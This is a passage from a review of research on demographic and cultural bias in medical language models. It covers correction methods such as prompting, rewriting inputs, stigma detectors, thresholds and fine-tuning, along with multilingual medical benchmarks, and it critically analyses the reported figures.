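*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared verdicts on sets of three cases that differed only in the person's demographic group. With thinking on, the share of sets with inconsistent verdicts fell from 0.30 to 0.10 in DeepSeek V3.1 and from 0.20 to 0.10 in GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.5. These round figures suggest there were few sets, perhaps ten, in which case the verdicts of GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.5 each became consistent in only one more set. The measure also does not show which group got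 the harsher verdict.

### Worked examples and associations that persist

In the Apple study *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompting changes a model's stereotypes. They gave the model 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun referred to. For each occupation, they took how often the model chose it when the pronoun was male and subtracted how often it chose it when the pronoun was female. The model's overall bias is the average absolute difference across occupations, and zero is ideal.

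They then correlated the differences measured with a task prompt with those measured without one, across 40 occupations. In four open models, the correlation was at least 0.94, so an occupation that a model associated with men before prompting stayed associated with men afterwards. Chain-of-thought prompts gave similar results. The table shows how several corrections affected Llama 3 8B, the smallest Llama model in the study.

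| Prompt | Bias (%) | Correlation with the unprompted model |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Instruction against bias | 25.8 | 0.96 |
| Model explains possible stereotypes, then answers | 29.0 | 0.97 |
| 100 worked examples against stereotype, weighted towards the most biased occupations | 15.1 | 0.91 |
| Neutral placeholders first, original words afterwards | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| Statement that most people in an occupation are of the less expected sex | 9.3 | −0.47 |

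The correlation measures whether the pattern of bias persists, not how large the bias is. If a prompt halved every occupation's bias, the correlation with the original would still be 1. The worked examples nearly halved the bias while the correlation stayed above 0.9, so prompts can reduce bias even though Sivakumar and colleagues found that it "transfers" through them. The negative correlation in the last row means that the bias was over-corrected and many stereotypes reversed.

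No method worked across all the models. The placeholder method left the correlation at 0.88 in the larger Llama model and above 0.9 in Mistral and Falcon. A stronger version of the opposite stereotype reversed the pattern in three models but left the correlation at 0.87 in Falcon. Results on questions about age, religion and other characteristics were also inconsistent. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (Salimian, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that worked examples helped inconsistently and sometimes made models less likely to reject a prejudiced question. Fine-tuning did better.

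The Apple study's percentages don't carry over to medicine, because resolving pronouns is very different from treating patients and the models it tested are old by 2026. Two of its findings do carry over. The same prompt worked differently in different models, as the triage study also found. Bias was also greater in ambiguous sentences. Without a correction, Llama's bias was 48.7% where the pronoun could refer to either person and 7.3% where only one reading was possible, and the eating disorder audit similarly found bias mainly in ambiguous cases. The most effective corrections are harder to use in medicine. Stating the opposite stereotype in a clinical prompt would mean giving the model false epidemiology, and replacing the patient's sex with a neutral placeholder can hide a fact the diagnosis depends on.

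### Similar past cases in intensive care

Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, prompted the model Qwen3-32B with its own past mistakes. They used records from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, for 45,153 adults in intensive care for the first time, of whom 14.4% died in hospital. The model used first-day data such as laboratory results, vital signs and severity scores to predict each patient's risk of death.

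The researchers first ran the model on the 31,607 patients in the training set and collected about 400 cases it got wrong. About two thirds were false alarms and the rest were missed deaths. GPT-4 compared versions of each case with a different age, sex or race, and the researchers flagged those where the prediction changed substantially.

For each new patient, a program looks for past cases with a similar age, the same sex and the same race. It then scores their clinical similarity:

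score = cosine similarity of the weighted clinical values − λ × (number of clinical thresholds on which the patients differ)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists of values are in the same proportions, and the weights give important measurements more influence. The score drops by a penalty, λ, for each measurement where the two patients fall on opposite sides of a medically important cut-off, even if their values are close. If λ were 0.05, a case with a similarity of 0.92 and two such differences would score 0.82. If the best case scores above 0.8, the program adds it to the prompt with its true outcome and a label for the type of bias. About 30% of patients have no match and get the standard prompt.

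On the 13,546 test patients, this raised the AUC from 0.806 to 0.873, slightly above the 0.866 of XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method trained on the same patients. A fairness instruction alone gave 0.791, and the instruction combined with step-by-step reasoning gave 0.785. The gap in missed deaths between men and women shrank from 8.3 percentage points to 0.3, and the gap between white and Black patients from 5.8 to 0.5, but the underlying rates of missed deaths are less encouraging.

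| Deaths the model missed (%) | Plain prompt | Fairness instruction | Instruction and reasoning | Similar case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30.6 | 33.6 | 24.2 | 25.9 |
| Women | 22.3 | 26.7 | 20.7 | 25.6 |
| White | 25.1 | 30.9 | 22.1 | 25.3 |
| Black | 19.3 | 23.5 | 17.5 | 24.8 |
| Asian | 24.3 | 27.8 | 21.7 | 22.2 |
| Other race | 33.6 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 27.5 |
| Aged 18–59 | 14.3 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 17.0 |
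| Aged 60 and over | 32.3 | 35.5 | 27.2 | 29.6 |

The gap between white and Black patients closed through levelling down, because the model missed more deaths among Black patients while the share it missed among white patients stayed almost the same. If Black patients in the test set died at the average rate, the model missed about 17 more of their roughly 300 deaths than before. Its performance also worsened for women, though it improved for men. The gap between white and Asian patients widened from 0.8 to 3.1 points, but this means little because the test set had only 154 Asian patients, with probably about 22 deaths among them.

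The study's tables are also inconsistent. In the main results, the case-based prompt has a sensitivity of 85.0%, which implies that it missed 15.0% of deaths, but the table of group rates shows that it missed about 26% among both men and women. The instruction and reasoning prompt has the opposite discrepancy. Its overall sensitivity of 63.2% implies that it missed 36.8% of deaths, but its miss rates by sex are only 24.2% and 20.7%. It therefore missed the most deaths of the four prompts in the main results, even though the group table shows that it reduced missed deaths in every group and did better than the case-based prompt in each. Neither the claimed gain in fairness nor the levelling down is secure until Zhang and colleagues resolve this inconsistency.

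Another problem is that the added case shows the model how to adjust for race. For a 57-year-old Asian man, the model lowered the predicted risk from 0.55 to 0.45, citing a tendency to overestimate risk in non-white patients. A white patient with identical results would presumably not get that reduction. The adjustment may be right on average if the overestimation was real, but it needs the same kind of evidence as a race term in a kidney equation.

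The design can't show how much of the effect comes from the solved example and how much from the correction for bias. A comparison with similar cases that carried no bias label, or that were found by a search that ignored race, would help to separate the two. Zhang and colleagues tested only Qwen3-32B, on patients from one hospital. They argue that the method should in principle work on other models because it requires no retraining, but in the triage study five models responded quite differently to the same prompt.

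### The case for prompting, and its weak points

Prompting is still the easiest correction to try. It works on closed models, a hospital can change or undo it in minutes, and a one-sentence instruction costs almost nothing to run. Case-based prompting costs more because someone must collect past errors with known outcomes and maintain the search program, but it needs no access to the model's weights.

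The effect depends heavily on wording. In Mardian and Liu's study, models added demographic details in 14% to 56% of answers, depending on how the equity instruction was phrased. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* compared three prompts meant to protect diagnoses from patients' own mistaken reasoning. One raised accuracy in all six models, by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Another, which asked the model to separate objective from subjective information step by step, raised accuracy by 2.0 points in Gemini 1.5 Pro but lowered it by 7.0 in GPT-4o Mini. Those models are old, but the newer triage results don't suggest that a hospital can now predict a prompt's effect by reading it.

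Other text in the prompt can also override an instruction. In Karvonen and Marks' hiring tests, instructions against bias worked well when the model had only a simple job description and a résumé, but the same instructions failed in more realistic tests. A demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates could also bring back the gaps between groups. These gaps favoured Black and female applicants, so a test only for bias against these groups would have missed them.

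A clinical prompt contains far more competing text, including years of notes and perhaps a rule that only the most urgent patients can have a bed today. A hospital therefore needs to test an instruction inside the full prompt it will use, including real notes and any limits on beds or appointments, and repeat the test after each model update.

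## Experiments on rewriting the input and checking the output

Telling a model to avoid bias leaves the text that can cause it in the prompt, where it can still influence the answer. A hospital can instead rewrite the text before the model processes it, or check the answer before anyone acts on it. Two studies from 2026 tested rewriting and seem to contradict each other. Rewriting patients' own accounts helped, but rewriting clinicians' stigmatizing notes did little.

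### One illness in three voices

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, measured how much models' answers to medical exam questions change when the case is told in a patient's words instead of a clinician's. They had a Google model retell 1,000 US medical licensing questions in three ways: as third-person clinical prose, as a first-person account full of worries about money and work (the socioeconomic voice), and as a first-person account full of family duty, tradition and bodily metaphor (the cultural voice). The instructions for the two first-person versions forbade demographic labels. An automatic check confirmed that each retelling contained every original fact, and three physicians who reviewed 300 retellings found nothing missing or altered.

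Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then answered the questions, and all did worse on both patient voices than on the clinical voice. Average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinical voice, 54.6% for the socioeconomic and 53.1% for the cultural. The overall loss was 9.6 points (95% interval 8.2 to 11.0). Larger models were more accurate, but their gaps were not detectably smaller. MedGemma, a medical model, had one of the widest gaps.

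One case concerns a 53-year-old shopkeeper who has become rude, forgetful and short of words. The right answer is Pick's disease, a form of dementia that changes behaviour and language. Eight of 11 models chose it when given the clinical version. In the cultural version, the man says he does not see "phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models took the metaphor for a symptom, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the socioeconomic version led to the same eight wrong answers and the man in it just says "I ain't seeing things". That version also ended with the complete original exam question, which rules out hallucinations too.

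The patient versions are also more than twice as long as the clinical one, only about half give the age as a number, and around 80% add at least one clinically relevant detail, such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues checked whether these differences explained the gap. The gap was no wider for longer versions or for those with more added details. Missing ages explained a little of it. In the 106 questions where both patient versions gave the age and added at most one relevant detail, the gap was still 6.5 points (2.6 to 10.5). In the 84 questions where the socioeconomic version included the full original text, it was 6.8 points.

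Singh and colleagues could not rule out two other explanations for the errors. They generated the patient voices at a much higher temperature than the clinical one (0.90 versus 0.25), and only the patient voices are in the first person. They therefore claim that models are sensitive to these retellings, not that voice alone causes the errors. A neutral paraphrase of each case, generated at the same temperature and length, would help show whether it does.

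Few patients are likely to talk like the shopkeeper in the cultural version, who says that "the names of common things hide from my tongue like shy birds". The physicians rated this voice the least realistic of the three, so the 9.6-point loss is not an estimate of the loss for real patients.

### Turning the account into a clinical vignette

The correction uses the same model twice. The model first rewrites the patient's account as a third-person clinical vignette, with instructions to keep every symptom, number, medicine, remedy and test result, to drop money worries, family pressure, emotion and metaphor, and to add nothing. It then answers from the vignette alone.

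Singh and colleagues compared this with several prompts and with a fixed schema (a form with set fields such as age, symptoms and medications). The table gives averages for 11 models. It leaves out OpenBioLLM, a medical model that rarely produced a usable rewrite and lost 38 points of accuracy when asked for one.

| Method | Accuracy, clinical voice (%) | Accuracy, patient voices (%) | Gap (points) |
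|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5 | 54.7 | 9.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6 | 58.6 | 9.0 |
| Instruction to ignore how the patient speaks | 63.2 | 54.7 | 8.5 |
| Reasoning and instruction | 66.3 | 58.7 | 7.7 |
| Fixed schema, then answer | 56.4 | 51.5 | 4.9 |
| Clinical vignette, then answer | 63.3 | 58.6 | 4.7 |

Rewriting the input halved the accuracy gap between the clinical voice and the patient voices. It raised accuracy for the patient voices by 3.9 points but lowered it for the clinical voice by 1.2 points. The best prompt removed only 22% of the gap. The instruction alone narrowed the gap by lowering accuracy for the clinical voice.

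However, the accuracy gap between clinical and patient voices overstates the benefit of rewriting. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy for the patient voices to 58.6%, the same as rewriting, but the gap stayed wide because reasoning also raised accuracy for the clinical voice. If no group may lose accuracy, reasoning is the better choice. Singh and colleagues suggest combining the two methods as a next step.

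Some of the improvement from rewriting also came from giving the model the exam's original question sentence in the second step, because many of the patient accounts had reworded it. Rewriting narrowed the gap by 3.3 points in the 207 questions where both patient versions already contained that sentence, and by 5.6 points in the rest.

The schema closed the gap as well as the vignette did, but it was 7.1 points less accurate overall and less accurate in every model. It kept 72% to 80% of the facts, depending on the voice, while the vignette kept 81% to 96%. The schema had no field for exposures or for remedies the patient had taken, and the model was instructed to discard home remedies. The result therefore applies to schemas that leave out relevant fields, and a better schema might be more accurate. Adding a reasoning step and a set of clinical calculators to the schema reduced overall accuracy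 further, to 50.8%, compared with 57.9% for a direct answer.

### Details the patient never gave

The models often broke the rule against adding anything. When they rewrote the patient voices, 34% of the vignettes stated a numerical age that the patient had not given, and that age was typically eight years off. The models invented a vital sign, laboratory value or dose in 29% of vignettes from the socioeconomic voice, 19% from the cultural voice and 8% from the clinical voice. Gemma 3 invented such values in 5% of its patient-voice vignettes and Ministral in 39%.

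About 12% of the invented values matched the original exam question, so the models seem to have memorized some cases from training, which could have inflated the benefit of rewriting. But in a sample that Singh and colleagues audited, each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point, so invented details do not explain the gain.

Many vignettes also included stock denials such as "no known drug allergies". This is usually harmless in an exam question, but on a ward someone might prescribe penicillin because of it. Vignettes contained an average of 3.1 unsupported relevant details when the patient spoke in the socioeconomic voice, 2.5 in the cultural voice and 0.7 in the clinical voice. A hospital that adopted rewriting to help these patients would therefore also add more invented details to their records.

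Singh and colleagues counted invented numbers with a simple program that searched for each number in the patient's account. An invented denial of a symptom is harder to catch, because the patient may have ruled the symptom out in other words. Singh and colleagues recommend that clinicians keep the original account in view and that the vignette never replace it in the record.

### When the clinician's wording is the problem

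*Artificial Intolerance* studied stigmatizing language in medical notes. For each of four conditions, researchers at Johns Hopkins University wrote a neutral note and a version with up to 21 stigmatizing phrases, seven each expressing doubt, blame and contempt. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, chose one of four plans for each patient. The least intensive plan scored 0, the two middle ones 50 and the most intensive 100.

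A single stigmatizing phrase significantly lowered the average score, and phrases expressing doubt had the largest effect. The wording influenced decisions far more than the patient's age, sex or race did. However, each condition had only one story, so the effects may be larger or smaller in other cases.

The researchers then had a model rewrite the note without stigmatizing language and choose a plan from its own rewritten version. In the prompt, they defined the three kinds of stigmatizing language and told the model to rephrase them, keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. They tried this only on the most biased model for each condition, and it helped less than extra reasoning effort did. They present the results only as a chart, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

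### Why rewriting helped in one study but not the other

The most likely explanation is that a rewrite can recover more from one kind of text than from the other. Removing a patient's money worries usually takes away nothing needed for the diagnosis. In a stigmatizing note, judgements have already replaced some of the facts. The neutral sickle cell note records that the man has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and typically needs opioids for them in the emergency department, while the stigmatizing version describes him only as "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently". The neutral note also records that he had trouble getting to an appointment and could not get a refill, while the other gives only that he "no-showed" and was "poorly compliant".

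The researchers kept vital signs and laboratory results identical in both sets of notes, but the stigmatizing notes omit the number of crises and the missed refill. Some of the drop in treatment may therefore be due to missing information. This would also limit what rewriting could achieve, because a rewrite cannot restore missing facts, especially if it must add nothing. Clinicians could rewrite the stigmatizing notes without seeing the neutral ones, and the models' decisions on those rewrites would show the best result that rewriting could produce.

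*Artificial Intolerance* offers a different explanation, that models fail to recognize stigmatizing language even though it influences them. This is plausible, but the researchers infer it from the models' decisions and do not report how many of the phrases remained after the rewrite. Singh and colleagues' method doesn't depend on the model recognizing a problem, because the model converts the whole account into a familiar format. Applying their instructions to the stigmatizing notes would show whether the format accounts for the difference in results.

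The choice of models explains less. Singh and colleagues used small open models, while the other team used leading commercial and open ones. But among the small models, the benefit of rewriting was unrelated to size, and the models with the widest gaps benefited most. Choosing the most biased model for each condition should therefore have favoured rewriting.

The measures also differ, because an exam question has a right answer, while the treatment score only measures how much treatment the model offers. In the sickle cell case, the largest opioid dose gets the top score, though the patient is described as "sleeping but easily arousable" as well as in severe pain. He takes strong opioids at home, so the large dose may be appropriate, but it would get the same score if it were not.

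The two studies conflict less when rewriting is compared with reasoning. For the affected patients, rewriting did as well as reasoning in one study and worse in the other.

### Finding stigmatizing language automatically

If models rewrite badly because they miss stigmatizing language, a dedicated detector could flag it. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to find such language about addiction in intensive care notes. It classified 97.2% of test notes correctly.

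Half of those test notes were stigmatizing, far above the normal rate, which was only 0.72% in 288,130 notes from another hospital. On these notes, the detector's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for stigmatizing and other notes, was 0.759, compared with 0.978 on a balanced sample from the same hospital. If the detector found 98% of the stigmatizing notes, a score of 0.759 means that only about 36% of its flags were correct, with roughly 3,600 false alarms and 2,000 correct flags. Clinicians may start to ignore all the flags if nearly two in three are false.

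The reference labels also have limits. Sethi and colleagues began with a list of terms such as "addict" and "drunk", then used rules and some expert review to exclude harmless uses. They counted notes without a listed term as non-stigmatizing. An addiction specialist checked 93 notes that the detector had flagged but the labels classed as non-stigmatizing, and found 10 of them stigmatizing. The detector reversed its answer on 45 of the 93 when the researchers asked it to explain.

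Models without fine-tuning depend heavily on the prompt. Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, tested two small Llama models on 3,643 hospital notes. Without examples in the prompt, the larger model found at most 18% of the stigmatizing notes and the smaller one 4%. With six examples, the larger model found 94%, but it also flagged 53% of the neutral notes, so its accuracy was only 70.2%. Many of its errors were in long notes about complex illness, where it mistook ordinary medical descriptions for judgements.

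A specific prompt detects stigmatizing language better than a generic one, at least in single sentences. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) used 5,043 sentences, each containing a suspect word. A generic prompt gave an average accuracy of 69.4% across five models. Pointing out the suspect word and describing common signs of stigma raised it to 80.7%. The best fine-tuned detector reached 94.5%, after training on more than 3,500 labelled sentences.

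The detectors can themselves be biased. In the same study, the share of stigmatizing sentences that a fine-tuned detector found differed by up to 10.8 percentage points between one age group and the median group, and by up to 5.1 points between men and women. For prompted models, these differences were at most 1.6 points. The fine-tuned detector was more accurate overall, but if a hospital corrected only the sentences it found, some groups' notes would stay more stigmatizing than others'.

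### What a detector leaves undone

A detector that checks only an AI's draft would miss stigmatizing language that clinicians add when they edit it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, studied AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note. They compared 66,297 drafted sections with the versions that clinicians signed. The share with at least one term from a list of stigmatizing words rose from 21.4% to 24.0% after editing. Clinicians added a listed term to 4,074 sections that had none and removed all listed terms from 2,371.

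The word list overcounts stigmatizing language. "Control" accounts for 35% of the matches in the drafts, and it has many ordinary medical uses, as in "blood pressure control". About three quarters of the net increase after editing comes from two words, "states" and "apparently". "Apparently" can express doubt about a patient's account, but "the patient states" is a routine way to report it. The finding that clinicians add stigma therefore depends heavily on how readers interpret those two words. Stronger examples such as "refused" also became more common, but by much smaller numbers.

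A detector only marks text, however accurate it is. Sethi and colleagues leave for future work the task of correcting the language without changing its meaning, and none of these detector studies tested whether flagging a note changes a later treatment decision. But a flag could help preserve information that automatic rewriting can't recover. If it appears while a clinician is writing "no-showed", the clinician may know that the patient's bus didn't come and can add that to the note. Months later, neither a model nor another doctor could learn this from the original note.

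### Adjusting the decision afterwards

A hospital can adjust the model's decision instead of the input, for example by giving each group its own threshold. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a patient needs emergency referral, and its estimates for women are 10 percentage points too low. Referring men at 50% and women at 40% would then treat equally ill patients alike. This needs no retraining, and it can find more of the ill patients in an under-served group without withdrawing care from anyone else, though it will usually produce more false alarms in that group.

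However, bias varies from case to case, as it did between the clear and the ambiguous eating disorder cases. If a man and a woman with the same findings both get an unbiased estimate of 45%, the separate thresholds refer only the woman to hospital. The correction would then create a new bias in cases that had none, even if the average referral rates matched.

Thresholds also require a probability, and many commercial services return only text. The hospital must know each patient's group and have enough cases with known outcomes to set a threshold for that group. The intensive care study of case-based prompting, for example, had too few Asian patients to set one reliably. Artsi and colleagues report that post hoc fairness constraints, which include thresholds, have reduced error gaps between groups in sandbox tests outside clinical use.

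Another option is to run each case under several identities and average the probabilities. If the model gives 55% when the patient is labeled a man and 45% when the same patient is labeled a woman, both get 50%. This removes the effect of the label without having to know the size or direction of the bias. Dialect and stigmatizing wording in the note can still affect the result, and averaging also removes differences that are clinically justified.

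A hospital could instead send a case to a doctor whenever the answers for two identities disagree. But Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model has an instability floor of 8.7%, so about 87 of every 1,000 decisions would go to a doctor even if the model had no bias.

### EquityGuard

EquityGuard is a method for training a model, not a filter on its answers, so it needs a model that the hospital or developer can train. In *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2024) used contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent similar inputs in similar ways. The aim was for the model to represent a case in nearly the same way with or without an irrelevant social detail.

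Artsi and colleagues write that EquityGuard improved fairness measures by 28% to 32% and narrowed performance gaps without reducing overall accuracy. The detailed results are less uniform. In one task, models ranked clinical trials by how well each trial suited a patient, with 100% meaning a perfect top ten. EquityGuard narrowed the range of Llama 3's scores across seven racial groups from 4.9 points to 0.5. The lowest scores rose, but the highest fell, from 72.6% to 70.5% for Asian patients. Results for other social labels varied much more.

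| Label added to the case | Llama 3: without EquityGuard (%) | Llama 3: with (%) | Mistral: without (%) | Mistral: with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBT+ | 57.4 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 63.3 |
| Low income | 81.3 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 56.7 |
| Unemployed | 83.4 | 87.4 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Disabled | 79.1 | 59.9 | 50.4 | 56.9 |
| Illiterate | 58.5 | 64.0 | 57.9 | 61.0 |
| Homeless | 66.8 | 71.3 | 65.4 | 68.8 |

With EquityGuard, the range of Llama 3's scores across these labels grew from 26 points to about 30, although Ji and colleagues describe performance as more consistent. Llama 3's score for disabled patients fell by 19 points, and Mistral's score for low-income patients fell by 17. A developer who looked only at the average improvement in fairness would miss both losses.

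EquityGuard did better on medical exam questions. Llama 3's average error rate fell from 21.2% to 19.8%. It also fell by 1.3 points on questions with no social label, so the extra training seems to have improved the model in general. In Mistral, the error rate fell for all six labels in the table. The gap between the highest and lowest rates still grew from 17.0 to 19.2 points, because the rate for low-income patients, already one of the lowest, fell most.

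### A second model as reviewer

A second model could read each answer and reject or revise biased ones. It might catch an unsupported remark that a patient probably won't take their tablets. It would have more trouble detecting unequal treatment, because it normally sees the answer for only one patient. For example, a stress test within three days looks like a sensible plan for a woman with chest pain, unless the reviewer can compare it with the guideline or with the answer for an otherwise identical man.

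It is also hard to tell whether the reviewer's changes have worked. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (Islam, 2026) studied this problem outside medicine, using climate change messages that language models had written for different audiences. One model edited pairs of messages, such as one for men and one for women, to make their tone more alike. A second model, the reviewer, accepted an edit only if its own rating of the difference fell. Gemma and Olmo, two models that had no part in the editing, then rated the edited pairs from 0 (no difference) to 3.

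The reviewer's own ratings were bound to improve, since it rejected every edit that did not improve them. Results from the two outside evaluators, Gemma and Olmo, were less certain. Under the simplest editing rule, Gemma's average rating of the difference between messages for men and women fell by 0.010, with a confidence interval that included zero. Olmo's fell by 0.028, with an interval that excluded zero, so only Olmo's ratings would support a claim that the correction worked. The two evaluators mostly agreed on the direction of change but often rated the same pair of messages differently. Olmo's average ratings were up to 0.78 points higher than Gemma's, far more than any effect of the editing.

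The results conflicted more sharply when Islam aimed the edits at a persuasion index, which scores a message on words of agency, certainty and command. Rule-based edits cut the difference in this index between messages for men and women from 0.727 to 0.309, but both outside evaluators found that the overall difference in tone had grown. A program that deletes listed stigmatizing words from medical notes could fail in the same way, by removing those words while the notes still convey doubt about the patient.

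Some accepted edits also changed the content. One changed both the age group the message addressed and a substantive recommendation, even though it had passed automatic checks on how much of the original wording it kept. Under the rule that edited the most messages, a separate automatic screen flagged a possible change of meaning in about 24% of all the pairs for men and women. Such a screen also raises false alarms, but edits to medical advice need a stricter check than shared wording, because changing one digit can change a dose.

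## Tests across languages, countries and cultures

Most of the corrections described so far aim to give the same answer to patients who differ only in identity, but giving everyone the same answer can itself be a form of cultural bias. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024), a collection of medical questions from African countries, gives several reasons why the right answer varies by place. Children in some communities may need the HPV vaccine earlier or later because of problems with access. The same skin lesion can look different in different populations. Cancer patients typically reach a doctor much later than in Western countries, which changes what the first visit has to deal with. Treatment also depends on which drugs and equipment the clinic has.

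Guidelines differ even between rich countries that rely on the same research. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compares guidelines for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. US doctors combine a bone density scan with a risk calculator that uses about 10 variables. The tool in German-speaking countries combines bone density, sex and age with about 50 other variables.

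Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it to each language's culture. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States wanted the same answer. At least three quarters of anthropologists in each country wanted the answer adapted. Respondents had to choose between these two extremes, even though some medical answers, such as how a drug works, are the same everywhere and others, such as advice on cancer screening, vary by country. Bui and colleagues found no benchmark that separates questions with one correct answer from those where the answer should vary.

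Language is also a poor guide to culture. As Bui and colleagues point out, a question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. *HerHealthEval* (2026), a test of how models understand women's health questions, therefore limits its claims to differences in language and style. A model could answer equally well in ten languages and still recommend a drug that the patient's clinic doesn't stock.

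### Who decides that an answer is biased

EquityMedQA, the collection of bias-provoking questions that Poulain and colleagues drew on for preference training, was an early attempt to measure these problems. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) assembled its 4,619 questions, including a set on tropical diseases, for *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*. Physicians, health equity experts and members of the public rated answers from Med-PaLM 2, an older Google medical model. The equity experts found bias in 12.6% of answers to EquityMedQA questions and 3.0% of answers to ordinary health questions.

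When three groups rated the same mixed set of questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of ratings, equity experts in 22.0%, and members of the public more often than either. The public may have been overcautious, but patients could still object to much in a correction that only physicians had approved. Physicians and equity experts also missed clear errors. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated the myth that Black and white patients differ in skin thickness, only one of five raters in each group flagged it. Pfohl and colleagues say that tests outside Western countries need raters who know those settings.

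Olatunji and colleagues recruited 621 contributors from 16 countries, who supplied 15,275 African medical questions in English, about 4,000 of them multiple-choice. Of the 30 models tested, GPT-4o did best on the experts' exam questions, with 79%, but this was 8.9 points below its score on US licensing questions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap was 5.6 points. The African questions may simply be harder. If unfamiliarity with Africa caused the gap, one would expect models to do worse on questions that mentioned African places, but they did relatively well on them. Trainees wrote most of those questions, however, so they may have been easier.

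The raters were 58 clinicians and 321 people without clinical training. The non-clinicians rated the models' answers to everyday health questions above the clinicians' answers, without knowing who had written each one. They judged relevance, helpfulness and local fit, but not whether the advice was correct.

A test's marking scheme can be culturally biased. Bui and colleagues describe a study by Dey and colleagues of a chatbot that gives Indian women information on reproductive health. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, marked down the chatbot's dietary advice because the fish it named did not match a list for the US market. It also rejected breastfeeding advice that left out US federal law. Training the chatbot to score higher on HealthBench would make it less useful to these women.

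Other tests penalize models for defaulting to Western medicine. The Africa Health Check benchmark, which Bui and colleagues also describe, found that models did this when asked about traditional herbal treatment. *TreeProbe* (2026) tests knowledge of Tibetan medicine and warns that models tend to substitute biomedicine or traditional Chinese medicine. These benchmarks measure knowledge of a tradition, which a doctor needs to understand what a patient is already taking. They don't show that the traditional treatment works, so a model with a higher score doesn't necessarily give better medical advice.

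### The same questions in several languages

*HealMed* (2026) is a test of 1,000 medical questions and statements in each of nine languages. Two medical experts fluent in English and the other language checked every translation. The table shows the average results for 14 models on fixed-choice tasks and for ten models on open questions, where another model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Language | Accuracy lost relative to English (points) | Open answers scoring below 3 (%) |
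|---|---|---|
| English | – | 10.3 |
| German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese | 2.1–6.5 | 17.4 |
| Thai | 5.9 | 22.8 |
| Swahili | 15.4 | 47.2 |
| Zulu | 28.9 | 59.7 |

Some models lose much more accuracy than others in languages with less digital text. The five commercial models scored only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages, which have the most digital text. Two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B, had almost the same overall accuracy, about 65%, but Qwen lost 26.8 points and Gemma 9.7. A hospital in a Zulu-speaking area that compared the two on overall accuracy alone would not see this difference.

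Translation errors can distort such results. *HealMed* compared its corrected questions with the original machine translations and found that scores shifted by an average of 5.8 points in Zulu and 4.9 in Thai, sometimes up and sometimes down. Every version also keeps the answer from the English original, so the test measures competence in a language but not whether the advice suits the place where people speak it.

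Using different judges for different languages can distort the comparison even more. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), two models answered 30 HealthBench questions in six languages. GPT-5.5 graded the English answers, while pairs of medical experts graded the others. Both models scored lowest in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.44 in English and 0.68 in Swahili. Because the graders differed, the English scores can't be compared with the rest.

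For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected questions from 101 community health workers in four districts of Rwanda. Expert evaluators scored language models' answers on 11 criteria that the researchers had adapted with local stakeholders, including understanding of the local context. On a five-point scale, four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, and a fifth, Meditron, produced nothing usable. The evaluators scored answers to different questions in each language, so part of that small difference may come from the questions.

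Models sometimes answer more accurately in a language other than English. *Assessing the adherence of large language models to clinical practice guidelines* tested eight models on 150 questions about Chinese medicine, and all eight were more accurate in Chinese than in English. The way people describe symptoms also matters within a language. Singh and colleagues found that accuracy in English fell when exam cases were retold in a cultural voice.

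### Prompts that name a country or a culture

The simplest correction is to tell the model where the patient lives or what their culture is. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) gave five models cases written by nurses from three Kenyan counties. They told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to use local guidelines where appropriate. Six family physicians practising in Kenya rated answers from the models and from local clinicians without knowing their source. For attention to regional, cultural and resource-specific factors, they gave OpenAI's o3 an average of 4.86 out of 5 and local clinicians an average of 4.33.

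This is good evidence that a model with such a prompt can produce advice that Kenyan doctors consider suitable. The researchers did not run the models without the prompt, so the results don't show whether it helped.

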